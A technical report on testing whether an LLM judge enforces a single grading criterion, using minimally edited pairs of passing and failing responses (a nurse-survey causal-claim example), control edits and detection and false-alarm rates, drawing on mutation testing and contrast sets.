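# Testing whether an LLM judge can enforce a criterion, with paired passing and failing examples

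## What it means to test a judge on one criterion

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades a response, usually written by another language model, against a written requirement and returns a verdict or a score. Developers turned to such judges because nobody can read every output of a system that answers thousands of people a day, and because older automatic measures, many of which count the words a response shares with a reference answer, reveal little about the response's quality. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), a paper on generating tests for judges, lists their current uses: assigning benchmark scores, selecting examples for fine-tuning, supplying reward signals for later training, and informing decisions to deploy a model or a prompt.

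A criterion is one written requirement that a response either meets or fails. This report's running example is "causal claims must match the study's design", which might appear in instructions for grading summaries of medical research. A rubric, a term from educational measurement, is a list of criteria that a judge applies together to one response. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of how rubrics are used with language models, lists four properties of a rubric: its criteria are in plain language, the relations between them are explicit, each is a separate unit, and each can be checked independently and repeatably.

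Some papers call a single criterion "a rubric", including *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). In that paper, the judge receives the context of a task and one criterion, and returns 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The paper uses binary verdicts because people can label yes/no requirements reproducibly, whereas a graded scale needs its own design and a good deal of subjective calibration.

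A particular judge may not apply a criterion the way human readers do, even if they all apply it the same way and the criterion's author had a repeatable check in mind. A criterion is enforceable for a given judge and prompt if, for the intended use, the judge catches enough of the responses that fail it and wrongly fails few enough of those that meet it.

### Why a clear criterion can go unenforced

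*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a small model, Mistral-7B, to reverse the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with a rubric for each. The conversations and responses were unchanged. A judge that follows the criterion should then reverse its verdict, but the judge did so in only 16.8% of pairs with responses from the model Gemma and 32.2% of pairs with responses from LLaMA. These figures may overstate the problem. A response that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin", so a judge is right to keep its verdict there. But such cases would have to be very common to explain a rate as low as 17%.

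Sometimes the judge doesn't receive the text it needs to apply the criterion. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) treats the judge as one part of a measurement process, in which the selection and rendering of the source material also affect the result. If the software around the judge cuts off the paragraph describing a study's methods, the judge cannot tell whether the study was a survey or a trial, even if the criterion is well worded.

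In other cases the judge has the material it needs but overrides it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges questions with an answer key, replaced some of the keys with answers that contradicted what the models had learned in training, and found that the judges often graded by their own knowledge. The usual prompting remedies helped only a little. A judge can easily make the same mistake with the study-design criterion. It may pass a sentence saying that long shifts lead to errors because the sentence is probably true, when the criterion is whether this study could show it.

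A judge can also fail to enforce a criterion because it isn't competent at the task. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Opus 4.8 grade short Python programs against an explicit rubric. One program had to merge intervals of numbers that touch, as (1, 2) and (2, 3) do. The winning candidate also merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which don't touch. The judge gave it a perfect score and cited the faulty line as the reason. When the same model tried to write the program itself, it succeeded once in three attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, succeeded in all three. In a single run with Haiku as the judge, only 4 of 96 candidates scored high but failed hidden tests, compared with 90 and 93 of 96 in two runs with Opus. The study covers only four small tasks and one family of judges, so it says little about model size in general. But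 it does show why a claim that a criterion is enforceable has to specify the judge, because one model could handle the same requirement that a stronger model mostly couldn't.

Giving the judge more instructions is not enough to solve these problems. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, warns that a detailed judging prompt doesn't by itself make a judge reliable, and it uses ordinary code for every check that code can make.

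High agreement with human graders also doesn't show that a judge can enforce a criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao point out that an aggregate agreement score doesn't describe how a judge responds when the thing it should be grading changes. Suppose 95 of 100 summaries meet the study-design criterion. A judge that passes every summary agrees with the human graders 95% of the time without enforcing the criterion at all.

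### One pair, two verdicts

The test supplies that missing change on purpose. It starts from a reference, which is a response known to meet the criterion:

> In this survey of 412 nurses, longer shifts were associated with more errors.

A minimal rewrite then turns it into a failing version:

> In this survey of 412 nurses, longer shifts caused more errors.

The second sentence fails because researchers running a survey record shifts and errors without changing either. Short-staffed wards may have both longer shifts and more errors, even if the shifts themselves do no harm, and survey data can't rule this out. Everything else in the two sentences is the same, including the topic, sample and tone, so any difference between the verdicts that isn't due to chance comes from the words that changed.

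The judge grades each sentence separately, without seeing the other, and should pass the first and fail the second. Four outcomes are possible.

| Verdict on the reference | Verdict on the failing version | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The judge enforced the criterion on this pair |
| Pass | Pass | The judge missed the violation |
| Fail | Fail | The judge rejected both, so its "fail" on the second carries no information |
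| Fail | Pass | The judge has the two the wrong way round |

The test needs both passing and failing examples, because a judge that fails every response would catch every violation, and one that passes every response would never raise a false alarm. The tester therefore uses a small set of pairs to measure the detection rate (the share of failing versions that the judge fails), the false alarm rate (the share of references that it wrongly fails), and the test pass rate (the share of pairs in which it judges both versions correctly).

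A third sentence, which changes "were associated with" to "were linked to", makes the test more precise. This control edit is in the same place as the failing edit and about as large, but the correct verdict is still a pass. A judge that fails this sentence is reacting to the wording and would presumably react to other harmless wording too.

A judge could pass all of these tests by failing any sentence that contains "caused". One more reference would expose this shortcut: "In this trial, which assigned 412 nurses at random to long or short shifts, longer shifts caused more errors." Random assignment makes the causal claim legitimate, so the sentence meets the criterion even though it contains "caused". Pairs drawn only from surveys would never reveal that the judge was ignoring the study's design.

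*MTVA-Bench* uses this method and calls a pair of records that differ in exactly one behaviour the most direct probe of a grader. It includes nine such pairs, each with a clean and a defective version, and every record was judged three times. In all five pairs about conversation, the defect changed the rating it was meant to change. Some other ratings changed too, partly because one behaviour can bear on two criteria. The aim is isolation, which means that the edit breaks the target criterion and no other. Isolation looks easy in the nurse pair, but if the rubric also contained "the summary is accurate", adding "caused" would make the summary fail that criterion too.

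### Where the idea comes from

Software testers met the same problem half a century ago. When a program passes all its tests, it may be correct, or the tests may be too weak to expose its errors. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, proposed a remedy now known as mutation testing. Cummings (2019), in *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing*, summarises the procedure. The tester makes a single syntactic change to a program to produce a "mutant", then runs the tests on it. If the mutant passes, the tests have a gap, and the programmer writes another test. This continues until the tests reject every mutant.

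Making such small changes rests on two assumptions. The first, which Budd, DeMillo and colleagues spell out in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, is that when a competent programmer writes an incorrect program, it is close to correct. The second is the coupling effect, the 1978 paper's claim that tests that uncover simple errors will in many cases uncover much more complex ones.

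When we test a judge, the judge corresponds to the test suite, the reference to the correct program, and the failing version to the mutant. *RubricCraft* (2026) makes much the same comparison. It calls a rubric a test oracle in natural language (in software testing, an oracle decides whether an output is right) and likens the rates of false passes and false fails to a mutation score, the share of mutants that the tests reject. The coupling effect is the part of the analogy least certain to carry over. A judge that catches "caused" in one sentence may still pass a summary that reports the association correctly but, two paragraphs later, advises hospitals to shorten shifts to reduce errors.

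Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used small label-changing edits to evaluate language models. They argued that test sets have systematic gaps, which let a model score well by using shortcuts. In SNLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the right answer is yes, so a model can learn to rule out yes when it sees them. To address this, they had experts slightly alter existing test items so that the right answer changed but the accidental cues remained. In one item, an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once she was picked" by NASA; changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events.

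Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set around an item *x* as a sample of items *x′* within some small distance of *x*, typically with a different correct label. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels every member correctly. The test pass rate applies this measure to sets of two, the reference and its failing version. On ten datasets, models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original items, by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues caution that a contrast set can show that a model draws the line in the wrong place but can't confirm that it draws the line in the right one, since nobody can label every possible neighbour of an item.

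Their experts wrote the edits by hand, in about a person-week for 1,000 items, because automating the work would usually require a model that could already do the task. Such models now exist for many tasks. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to produce 3,000 contrast examples from SNLI, a tenth of which were reviewed by hand. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) prompts a model for the smallest edit that makes one target criterion fail while the others still hold. But a model that misunderstands a criterion may also make the wrong edit when asked to break it, so the pairs need checking before anyone relies on them.

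An earlier form of the control edit appears in CheckList, the testing method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). CheckList has three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test, modelled on unit tests in software, is a set of simple examples with known answers. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test changes something that should matter and checks that the output shifts in a given direction or to a given label. *Beyond Accuracy* applies these tests to commercial systems that rate the sentiment of text. Google's system failed 20.8% of the invariance tests that swapped one place name for another in a tweet. In a directional test that added a phrase such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines, its rating became more positive in 34.6% of cases. The nurse test uses all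 three kinds. The reference is a simple example with a known answer, the "caused" edit is a directional test with a target label, and the "were linked to" edit is an invariance test.

How an edit should change a judge's score depends on the criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao give the example of added detail, which should lower a score for concision and may raise one for coverage. So a fixed set of edits won't work for every criterion, and a person or model has to work out what would make a response fail each one.

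Gozel's paper also has a recent parallel from code. Before relying on a hidden test suite to decide which programs were correct, Gozel wrote sixteen deliberately broken programs, with faults such as suppressed errors and boundary mistakes, and ran the suite on them. The suite correctly failed fifteen of them, and it passed the correct solutions. This also exposed a gap in the checks on error handling, which Gozel repaired.

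The sixteenth program rearranges the caller's own list while sorting it, and it passed because the only check for that fault used a list that was already in order. Gozel then tried to trace every check back to a sentence in the task's specification, and found two that no sentence justified. One of them was the check against altering the input. The specification therefore never prohibited the sixteenth program's fault, and it is arguable whether the suite should have rejected the program at all. Pairs for judges can have the same problem. When a judge passes a failing version, the judge may be unable to detect the fault, or the version may not actually fail the criterion as written.

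### What to call it

"Unit test" already has another meaning in this field. *LMUNIT* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) introduced "natural language unit tests", which are explicit criteria for the quality of a response. Its model scores a response to a prompt against a unit test, with an optional written rationale. Those tests evaluate the response, whereas the nurse test evaluates the judge, using responses whose correct verdicts are known in advance. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also generate contrasting responses that satisfy a criterion to different degrees, but they use them to train the scoring model.

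"Enforceability unit test" describes the procedure well enough, but it isn't an established term, and no paper appears to have introduced it. The terms used in the literature include perturbation tests, behavioural tests, counterfactual responses and sensitivity. *RubricRobustness*, which damages answers that a grader has already scored and checks whether the score falls, uses "perturbation" and "sensitivity". Ludwick and Hsiao write about behavioural testing and metamorphic testing, a software engineering term for checking whether an output changes as it should when the input changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* uses "counterfactual rubrics" and "criterion-sensitive", and *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence* uses "criterion fidelity". These last two papers reverse the nurse test by changing the criterion and keeping the responses fixed, which shows whether the judge is following the criterion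 at all, rather than whether it notices a violation.

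## How the pairs are built and checked

Building a test takes seven steps.

1. Fix the line between meeting the criterion and failing it.
2. Collect references that differ from one another.
3. Confirm that each reference meets the criterion.
4. Turn each reference into a failing version with the smallest possible edit.
5. Make a control edit to each reference.
6. Check every version without using the judge under test.
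7. Run the judge on each version separately.

The last step is easy. Most mistakes happen earlier, when a version is given the wrong label and the tester later marks the judge down for a correct verdict.

### Where the criterion draws the line

Someone has to decide where a criterion's limit is before anyone can write a response that falls just short of it. *RubricArmor* (2026), a method that repairs rubrics after adversarial responses expose a defect, has a model review each repaired set of criteria. Each criterion must check one requirement, avoid overlap with the others, and state the facts or conditions that a judge needs, "with a clear pass boundary".

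The criterion "Causal claims must match the study's design" doesn't yet have a clear boundary between passing and failing. For example, it's unclear whether a summary of a survey may say that longer shifts "may cause" errors or "raise the risk" of them. A tester could settle this by adding two sentences: "If the study did not assign people at random, the summary fails when it states that one thing caused, raised or reduced another. It passes when it reports an association or calls the cause unproven." Two people who apply this rule should nearly always agree, which matters more for the test than subtlety. An epidemiologist would still find the rule too crude, because some studies without random assignment do support causal conclusions.

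Instructions that leave a boundary undefined can spoil an otherwise careful test. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific sentences to claim more than their evidence supports, which is close to what the nurse criterion prohibits. They also made harmless edits as controls, and three annotators labelled both kinds. Some of the harmless edits only explained a term, such as changing "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", and the instructions didn't say how to treat an added description. In a batch of 46 such additions, one annotator thought 32 changed how much the sentence claimed, while the other two almost never thought so. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the same annotator agreed with the others 87.7% of the time on the main batch.

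### Choosing and confirming the references

The references should cover the range of responses that the judge will grade. For the nurse criterion, they should include surveys, randomised trials and studies that follow people over time, with the main claim sometimes in the first sentence and sometimes in a recommendation at the end. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 750 tasks from HealthBench and 750 from RubricBench, a collection with expert-written criteria for safety, coding, science and other subjects. They mostly kept the original mix of topics and rubric lengths, so that no one kind of task dominated.

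Some references have more places to edit than others. For example, a sentence may contain several hedges that an editor could remove, such as "may" and "in some patients". Chen and colleagues give each original sentence equal weight because pooling every possible edit would let these sentences dominate the result.

Then someone has to confirm that the references pass. Qian and colleagues checked each reference response against every expert criterion for its task and revised any that fell short. A slightly longer nurse summary shows why this matters: "In this survey of 412 nurses, longer shifts were associated with more errors, so shorter shifts will reduce errors." The first half is fine, but the second half makes a causal claim that the survey can't support. If the tester used this summary as a reference, a judge that correctly failed it would appear to have raised a false alarm.

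### The failing edit

*Rubrics on Trial* uses minimal edits to decide whether a proposed criterion belongs in a rubric, but its editing prompt would suit a judge test almost unchanged. The editing model receives the task, the finished reference, the target criterion and the other criteria in the rubric. It must break only the target, leave the remaining content, grammar and organisation alone, and stop as soon as the target fails. It must also check that it has broken the criterion and not just changed the wording. It returns the complete answer, with no notes about the change. If a later check rejects the edit, the model receives that feedback and revises the same reference.

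Chen and colleagues give their editing model less freedom. In the prompt, they specify one type of edit, such as removing a hedge or widening the population, forbid any change to the facts, and require the length to stay within 10% of the original. Specifying the type lets the tester choose the mix of violations. A model left to choose its own edits might well write "caused" every time, and the test would cover only one way of overclaiming.

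For their wider range of criteria, Qian and colleagues removed required information, altered facts, broke formatting rules, left out safety warnings, changed the conditions under which advice applies, and added behaviour that a criterion prohibits.

The nurse sentence shows how an edit can go wrong. Suppose it is part of a longer summary, and the rubric also contains the criterion "figures match the study".

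| Edit | Resulting text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good failing edit | In this survey of 412 nurses, longer shifts caused more errors. | Breaks the target criterion and changes nothing else |
| Deletes the sentence | (nothing) | The summary no longer makes a causal claim, so it still meets the criterion |
| Adds a typo | In this survey of 412 nurses, longer shifts caused more erors. | A judge may fail it for the spelling |
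| Breaks a second criterion | In this survey of 214 nurses, longer shifts caused more errors. | A judge may fail it for the wrong number |
| Good control edit | In this survey of 412 nurses, longer shifts accompanied more errors. | Same place, same grammar, and the correct verdict is still "pass" |

The deletion is the worst of the three faulty edits because it produces a wrong label. The test would record a missed violation when a judge correctly passes the shortened summary. The other two edits break the criterion, but they also give the judge a second reason to fail the response, so a judge that ignores causal claims entirely could still fail both.

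In a longer response, an edit can also create a contradiction. If one sentence now says that shifts "caused" errors while another still says that the survey can't establish a cause, a judge can fail the summary for inconsistency without considering the study's design. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for judges of step-by-step reasoning, may have this problem. It replaces one step in the middle of a correct chain with a plausible step that doesn't follow and leaves the other steps unchanged, so later steps may still rely on the original step.

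The tester also has to decide how obvious the violation should be. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, ask for rewrites that "clearly" violate the rubric. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) instead filters its planted errors for subtlety, and retries any that score below 4 out of 5, up to three times. Of the 2,092 items, 431 never reached the threshold, and more than half of those were omissions of something critical. One of the paper's authors read all 431, confirmed that the error was there and had the right label, and kept them. Leaving them out changed no judge's result on any condition by more than 2.4 points, so the obvious errors had little effect on that benchmark. They would matter more in a set of twenty pairs, where a handful of blatant violations can make a judge look much better than it is.

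Long records are harder to edit than single answers. Dev and colleagues edited transcripts of AI agents that had received harmful requests. One model planned the changes, a second rewrote the messages in turn, and a third kept track of how the conversation had changed. A human reviewer still had to change 14 of the 16 transcripts meant to violate the rubric, but only 2 of the 16 meant to pass it. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the safety guardrails of GPT-4o, the editing model. The same problem is likely when testing any safety criterion, since the failing version has to contain behaviour that models learn to avoid. The reviewer made no changes to the single-response edits for the paper's other three benchmarks.

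### The control edit

A control edit has to be harmless under the criterion being tested. Chen and colleagues note that making a sentence more formal is harmless if the criterion concerns accuracy, but not if it concerns tone. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it is harmless, since changing "some" to "all" can reverse the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not change it.

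"Accompanied" is a better control than "were linked to" for the nurse sentence because, like "caused", it is a single active verb with "longer shifts" as its subject. If the judge fails both versions, it may be reacting to the short, blunt phrasing, but failing only the "caused" version rules out that explanation.

Control edits gave Chen and colleagues more trouble than failing edits, although they look easier to make. Majority votes confirmed 246 of 288 failing edits, but only 96 of the 190 control edits ended up in the results. Of the 98 controls that changed formatting, formality or the order of clauses, 96 were confirmed. The other 92 belonged to two types that made sentences longer, and the paper excluded both types because the annotators agreed too rarely about them. At first, the editing model had also padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which sound like filler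 but assert something the evidence never showed. In the first batch of 46, the annotators' majority found a change in the claim in 67.4% of cases.

Three rewrites of the prompt failed to stop the padding. Using ordinary code to check each pair for a fixed list of forbidden phrases, before any model saw it, brought the rate down to 10.9%. But agreement among the annotators stayed low because they disagreed about added descriptions. The researchers had already dropped a sixth type of control, adding a hedge, after realising that a hedge changes the strength of a claim.

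For a small test, this suggests using synonyms, reordering and formatting as controls, and avoiding anything that adds words. Dev and colleagues use similar controls, including blank lines, extra spaces and paraphrases. They also use longer and shorter rewrites that are supposed to keep the same facts, which is worth checking before relying on them.

### Checking that only one criterion broke

*Rubrics on Trial* keeps a pair only if a verifier model returns the right verdict in four checks:

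| | Target criterion | Every other criterion in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Pass | Pass |
| Failing version | Fail | Pass |

In the paper's notation, *v*(*x*, *a*, *c*) is the verifier's verdict on answer *a* to query *x* under criterion *c*, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If *a*⁺ is the reference and *a*⁻ the failing version, the checks require *v*(*x*, *a*⁺, *c*) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *a*⁻, *c*) = 0 for the target criterion *c*, and a verdict of 1 on both answers for every other criterion. The checks on the target criterion establish that the edit made the answer fail *c*, and the checks on the other criteria establish that it left them satisfied. A rubric with ten criteria therefore requires twenty verdicts for each pair.

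These checks don't measure the size of the edit, so a complete rewrite can pass them. They also can't detect damage that the rubric doesn't cover, such as the typo in the nurse example. DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs the checks and also writes and edits the answers, so it may fail to detect its own mistakes.

Qian and colleagues applied the same principle to more complicated edits. They arranged each task's criteria in a tree, with related criteria under a shared heading. After each edit, they graded the response again on every criterion and kept it only if the targeted verdicts changed and all the others stayed the same. Otherwise they revised it, or discarded it if they couldn't isolate the change. From 1,500 tasks, they obtained 1,498 responses that failed exactly one criterion, 1,482 that failed several under one heading, and 1,409 that failed several under different headings. These counts suggest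 that changes can usually be isolated, at least for criteria that experts wrote to be separate. They don't show how often a first attempt succeeds, because Qian and colleagues allowed revisions.

The same study gave the edited responses to two judges, which had to identify every criterion that a response failed and no others. On the single-criterion edits, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 26.8% of responses and Llama 3.1 405B for 33.9%. Even a judge that is right on each criterion 90% of the time, independently, would get all of a ten-criterion rubric right only 35% of the time. The reported rates are therefore not detection rates, and many of the errors may be false alarms on criteria that the edits didn't target.

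The wording around a criterion also mattered. When the judges saw the headings above each criterion, their scores on the single-criterion edits rose by 3.9 and 3.3 points. Replacing those headings with unrelated ones generally lowered the scores, mostly by less than two points. The test should therefore use the same prompt that the judge will use in practice, including any headings or neighbouring criteria.

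### When the failing version is simply a worse answer

A pair can pass all four checks and still be a poor test. *Rubrics on Trial* gives an example in which the question is which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime. The rubric has one criterion, that the answer selects 29. The target is a second, rather pointless criterion that requires the answer to check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps.

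The reference factorises 21, 27 and 33, then explains that 29 has no divisors except 1 and itself. To break the two-step criterion, the editing model deletes the reasoning and leaves only "Answer: (C)". The pair passes every check because the edited answer still selects 29 and no longer has two steps. But the edited answer is also much worse, because it explains nothing. A model that compares the two prefers the reference for its explanation, and this preference is wrongly attributed to the two-step criterion.

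To fix this, a model first writes the best answer it can that breaks the target criterion but meets all the others. The prompt allows it to introduce an error only if no correct answer could break the target. For the prime-number question, it writes a single step: 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, so the answer is (C). A minimal edit then makes this answer comply by splitting the step in two. The comparing model rates the two versions as equally good, so the system rejects the criterion as unnecessary.

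*Rubrics on Trial* requires a criterion to win both comparisons. With both kinds of pair, its finished rubrics favored the better of two responses 79.2% of the time on average across nine evaluation sets. This fell to 76.1% without the pairs that start from a strong violation, and to 77.3% without the pairs that start from a compliant answer. These results are evidence about choosing criteria and only indirect evidence about judges.

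The flaw itself carries over directly, though. If every failing version is a damaged copy of a good answer, a judge can pass the test by failing whatever looks damaged, without applying the criterion at all. Starting from a strong violation closes off that route. For the nurse criterion, a tester might begin with this sentence:

> In this survey of 412 nurses, longer shifts drove up errors, even after the researchers took ward size and experience into account.

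The example is specific and well written, and it mentions a sensible precaution, but it fails under the boundary set above because nobody assigned the shifts at random. Changing "drove up errors" to "went with more errors" makes it pass. Here the edited version meets the criterion, so a judge that fails text for showing signs of editing would get this pair wrong. Including both edits that make a text pass and edits that make one fail makes the test harder to pass by accident.

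For some criteria, a failing answer can't be a good one. If a criterion requires the answer to select 29, for example, an answer that doesn't is wrong, however well written it is. In such cases, the tester can only make sure that the failing version isn't worse in other ways too.

### Why the judge can't check its own test

Using the judge under test to check the pairs ruins the measurement, even though the judge is already set up to apply the criterion. Suppose a tester has 100 failing versions, all correctly labeled, and the judge catches 60 of them. If the tester uses the judge to confirm the labels and discards the 40 versions that it passes, only the 60 it catches remain. The judge's measured detection rate is then 100% instead of 60%.

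Discarding references can also hide the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly fails the nurse trial, where "caused" is legitimate, and the tester discards that reference as faulty, the results will omit a false alarm.

Using a different model to check the pairs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it if the two models tend to miss the same violations. Suppose the judge catches 60 of 100 violations, and the checking model recognises 54 of those 60 but only 10 of the 40 that the judge misses. The tester keeps the 64 versions that the checker recognises. The judge catches 54 of them, so its detection rate appears to be 84% instead of 60%. The rate would stay at 60% only if the checker's misses were unrelated to the judge's.

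Models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to grade other models' answers to benchmark questions. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same wrong answer. It overstated accuracy especially for models from its own provider or family.

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem while building their test. An early version kept a failing edit only if a model judged that it made the sentence claim more. The model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim more certain, for instance by removing "may". Each time, its note identified the change but treated it as unimportant. With this filter, the test would have contained only violations that a model can already detect.

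In the final version, the checking model still answered the question, but its answer no longer determined which pairs were kept. It detected 24.1% of 957 edits that widened what a claim covers and 8.8% of 794 edits that made a claim more certain. People had not labelled all of those pairs, so some of the edits may have changed nothing. But in the smaller set that people did label, they confirmed 81% of the widening edits and 90% of the certainty edits. The filter would therefore have discarded most of the valid pairs, and a larger share of the certainty edits than of the widening edits.

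Their remedy is to divide the work between people and models from different families. A model from one family makes the edit. A model from a second family checks points that don't require a verdict on the criterion, such as whether the facts are the same, the register is comparable, and the edit is of the type requested. People decide whether the edited sentence claims more than the evidence supports. The judges come from one or more other families.

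Three annotators each labelled all 478 pairs. They saw the two sentences in random order alongside the evidence, without knowing which one was the edit or what any model had said about it. They chose the sentence that went beyond the evidence, or "neither", or "cannot tell", and had to quote the words that went too far so that others could see what a disagreement was about. Any two annotators agreed 85.2% of the time on average. The researchers had decided beforehand to exclude any type of edit with agreement below 75%, because below that level it's doubtful whether people share a standard that the judge could be failing to meet.

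The second model's checks and the length limit removed 24.2% of the pairs before people saw them, so models still have some influence on which pairs are kept. But those checks don't depend on whether a model recognises the violation, so they should favour the judges much less than checks that do.

Other researchers separate the roles less completely. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, built pairs to train a small judge. One DeepSeek model wrote each response with the opposite label. Another DeepSeek model saw the two responses in both orders and had to identify the one that met the criterion, and the researchers kept the pair only if it was right both times. They deliberately didn't use the judge they were training, a Qwen model, to check the pairs. Dev and colleagues edited with GPT-4o mini and validated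 with Gemini 3 Pro, then tested judges that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so two of the judges came from the same model families as the models that built the test.

Relying on models may be the only practical choice when training needs thousands of pairs, but a test of one criterion might have thirty, which two people can label in an afternoon.

### Surface leakage

Even correctly labelled pairs can give away the answer. If the failing version is always shorter, a rule that looks only at length will get every pair right. Because of this surface leakage, a good score may not show that the judge understood the criterion.

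Chen and colleagues looked for it in five public datasets that researchers use to evaluate judges and reward models. They trained simple classifiers that couldn't assess the content of a response. One used only its length, another used ten crude measures, such as the number of line breaks and the proportion of capital letters, and a third used short strings of characters. On the four datasets that contain pairs of responses to the same prompt, the classifiers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, where guessing would give 50%. The fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, has ratings of individual responses instead of pairs.

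The highest figure, 67.4%, was for MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes. This may be because people tend to prefer longer or better-formatted answers. The lowest, 54.7%, was for RM-Bench, which presents each response in three styles so that style doesn't give away the label. RewardBench was designed to stop longer responses from having an advantage, but choosing the shorter response now gives the right answer in 59.7% of pairs.

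Most of these figures are not far above chance, but leakage can be nearly total. In another dataset, where the way each response was generated determined its label, the classifiers chose correctly in 99.6% of pairs.

An LLM judge that has never seen the test can't learn such a pattern from it. The danger is that the judge already has a preference that happens to match the pattern, or that someone adjusts its prompt until it passes these particular pairs. Training a judge on pairs with this pattern would be worse, because the pattern would be the easiest thing to learn.

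Thirty pairs are too few to train a reliable classifier, but a tester can find the obvious leaks by counting words. Changing "were associated with" to "caused" removes two words, so if every edit were like this, the failing version would always be shorter. Some edits should make the failing version longer, such as changing "accompanied more errors" to "were the reason for more errors". The tester should also check whether any single word appears in every failing version but in none of the references, a pattern the nurse trial prevents.

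Another approach is to look at which edits the judges catch. In *C2-Faith*, the judges' accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% depending on the type of edit, and it didn't rise or fall with how similar the new step looked to the old one. Even the most similar replacements mostly changed a number or an operator that the logic depended on. This makes it less likely that the judges were reacting to odd-looking text, but they may still have noticed contradictions with later steps.

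### One version at a time

The judge should see each version alone, in a new conversation, because in practice it will receive one summary and have to notice the problem without a second version for comparison. Showing both at once and asking which one breaks the criterion is a different and usually easier test, because the comparison reveals what changed. The two nurse sentences, for example, differ only in "were associated with" and "caused", so a judge hardly needs the criterion to guess which one is at fault.

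A judge can rank two versions correctly and still fail to enforce the criterion. If the pass mark is 6 out of 10 and the judge gives the passing version 8 and the failing version 7, it has ranked them correctly but passed both. Separate verdicts are also harder to get right by luck. A judge that guesses will choose the right version from a pair half the time, but will give correct separate verdicts on both versions only a quarter of the time.

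LLM judges can pick a winner between two responses even when they score them almost the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score paired responses separately on a ten-point scale. The average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither model scored one side significantly higher overall. When the same models had to choose between the responses, they still picked winners, and on many questions with tiny gaps the winner changed from one run to the next.

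Evidence is mixed on whether a judge is more accurate when it sees items singly or in pairs. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like responses sound in 47 languages, models graded each response on a five-point rubric. Showing them two responses together raised macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every grade equal weight, by up to 12.4 points. But in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), grading items singly did as well as comparing pairs or better on three datasets, when the prompt included five worked examples and the grade was an average over the model's possible scores. The worked examples may explain part of the difference between the studies, because they give the model something to compare with.

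The clearest evidence that comparing two responses and judging a single one draw on different abilities comes from training. Zangooei and colleagues trained versions of a small judge on six criteria and tested each on single responses. The untrained model had an average macro-F1 of 74.5. Training only on side-by-side comparisons raised it to 75.9, training only on single responses raised it to 87.9, and training on both raised it to 90.4. Comparisons alone barely improved single verdicts, even though the pairs came from the same material and the responses in each pair differed mainly in whether they met the criterion.

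The format of the test should match how the judge will be used. If the judge will choose the better of two drafts, the tester should show it both versions side by side and run every pair in both orders. If the judge will pass or fail one response at a time, it should give each version a separate verdict.

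## What a pass rate proves

Each pair has four possible outcomes, and counting them gives the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the test pass rate. Suppose a tester runs 20 pairs on the study-design criterion, each with its own reference, and gets this result:

| Verdict on the reference | Verdict on the failing version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | 14 |
| Pass | Pass | 5 |
| Fail | Fail | 1 |
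| Fail | Pass | 0 |

The judge failed 15 of the 20 failing versions, so its detection rate *D* is 75%. It wrongly failed one of the 20 references, so its false alarm rate *F* is 5%. It judged both versions correctly in 14 pairs, so its test pass rate is 70%.

The three rates are connected. Subtracting *F* from *D* cancels the pairs in which the judge failed both versions. What remains is the share of pairs it got right minus the share it got backwards, so:

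test pass rate = *D* − *F* + share of pairs judged backwards

Here that is 75% − 5% + 0% = 70%. Backwards pairs should be rare for any judge worth testing, so the test pass rate is usually close to *D* − *F*, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. A judge that catches every violation but rejects 30% of good references could also have a 70% pass rate, so the tester should report all three rates.

A judge that passes everything is right about every reference and wrong about every failing version, so it scores 50% on single items and 0% on pairs. A judge that fails everything gets the same scores. A judge that guesses at random, failing each text with probability *f*, gets *f*(1 − *f*) of the pairs right on average. That is at most 25%, which a judge reaches by flipping a fair coin, and the coin flipper also scores 50% on single items. So a test pass rate of 25% is no better than guessing, and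 a rate well below that usually means that the judge gives both versions the same verdict.

### Invariance and sensitivity

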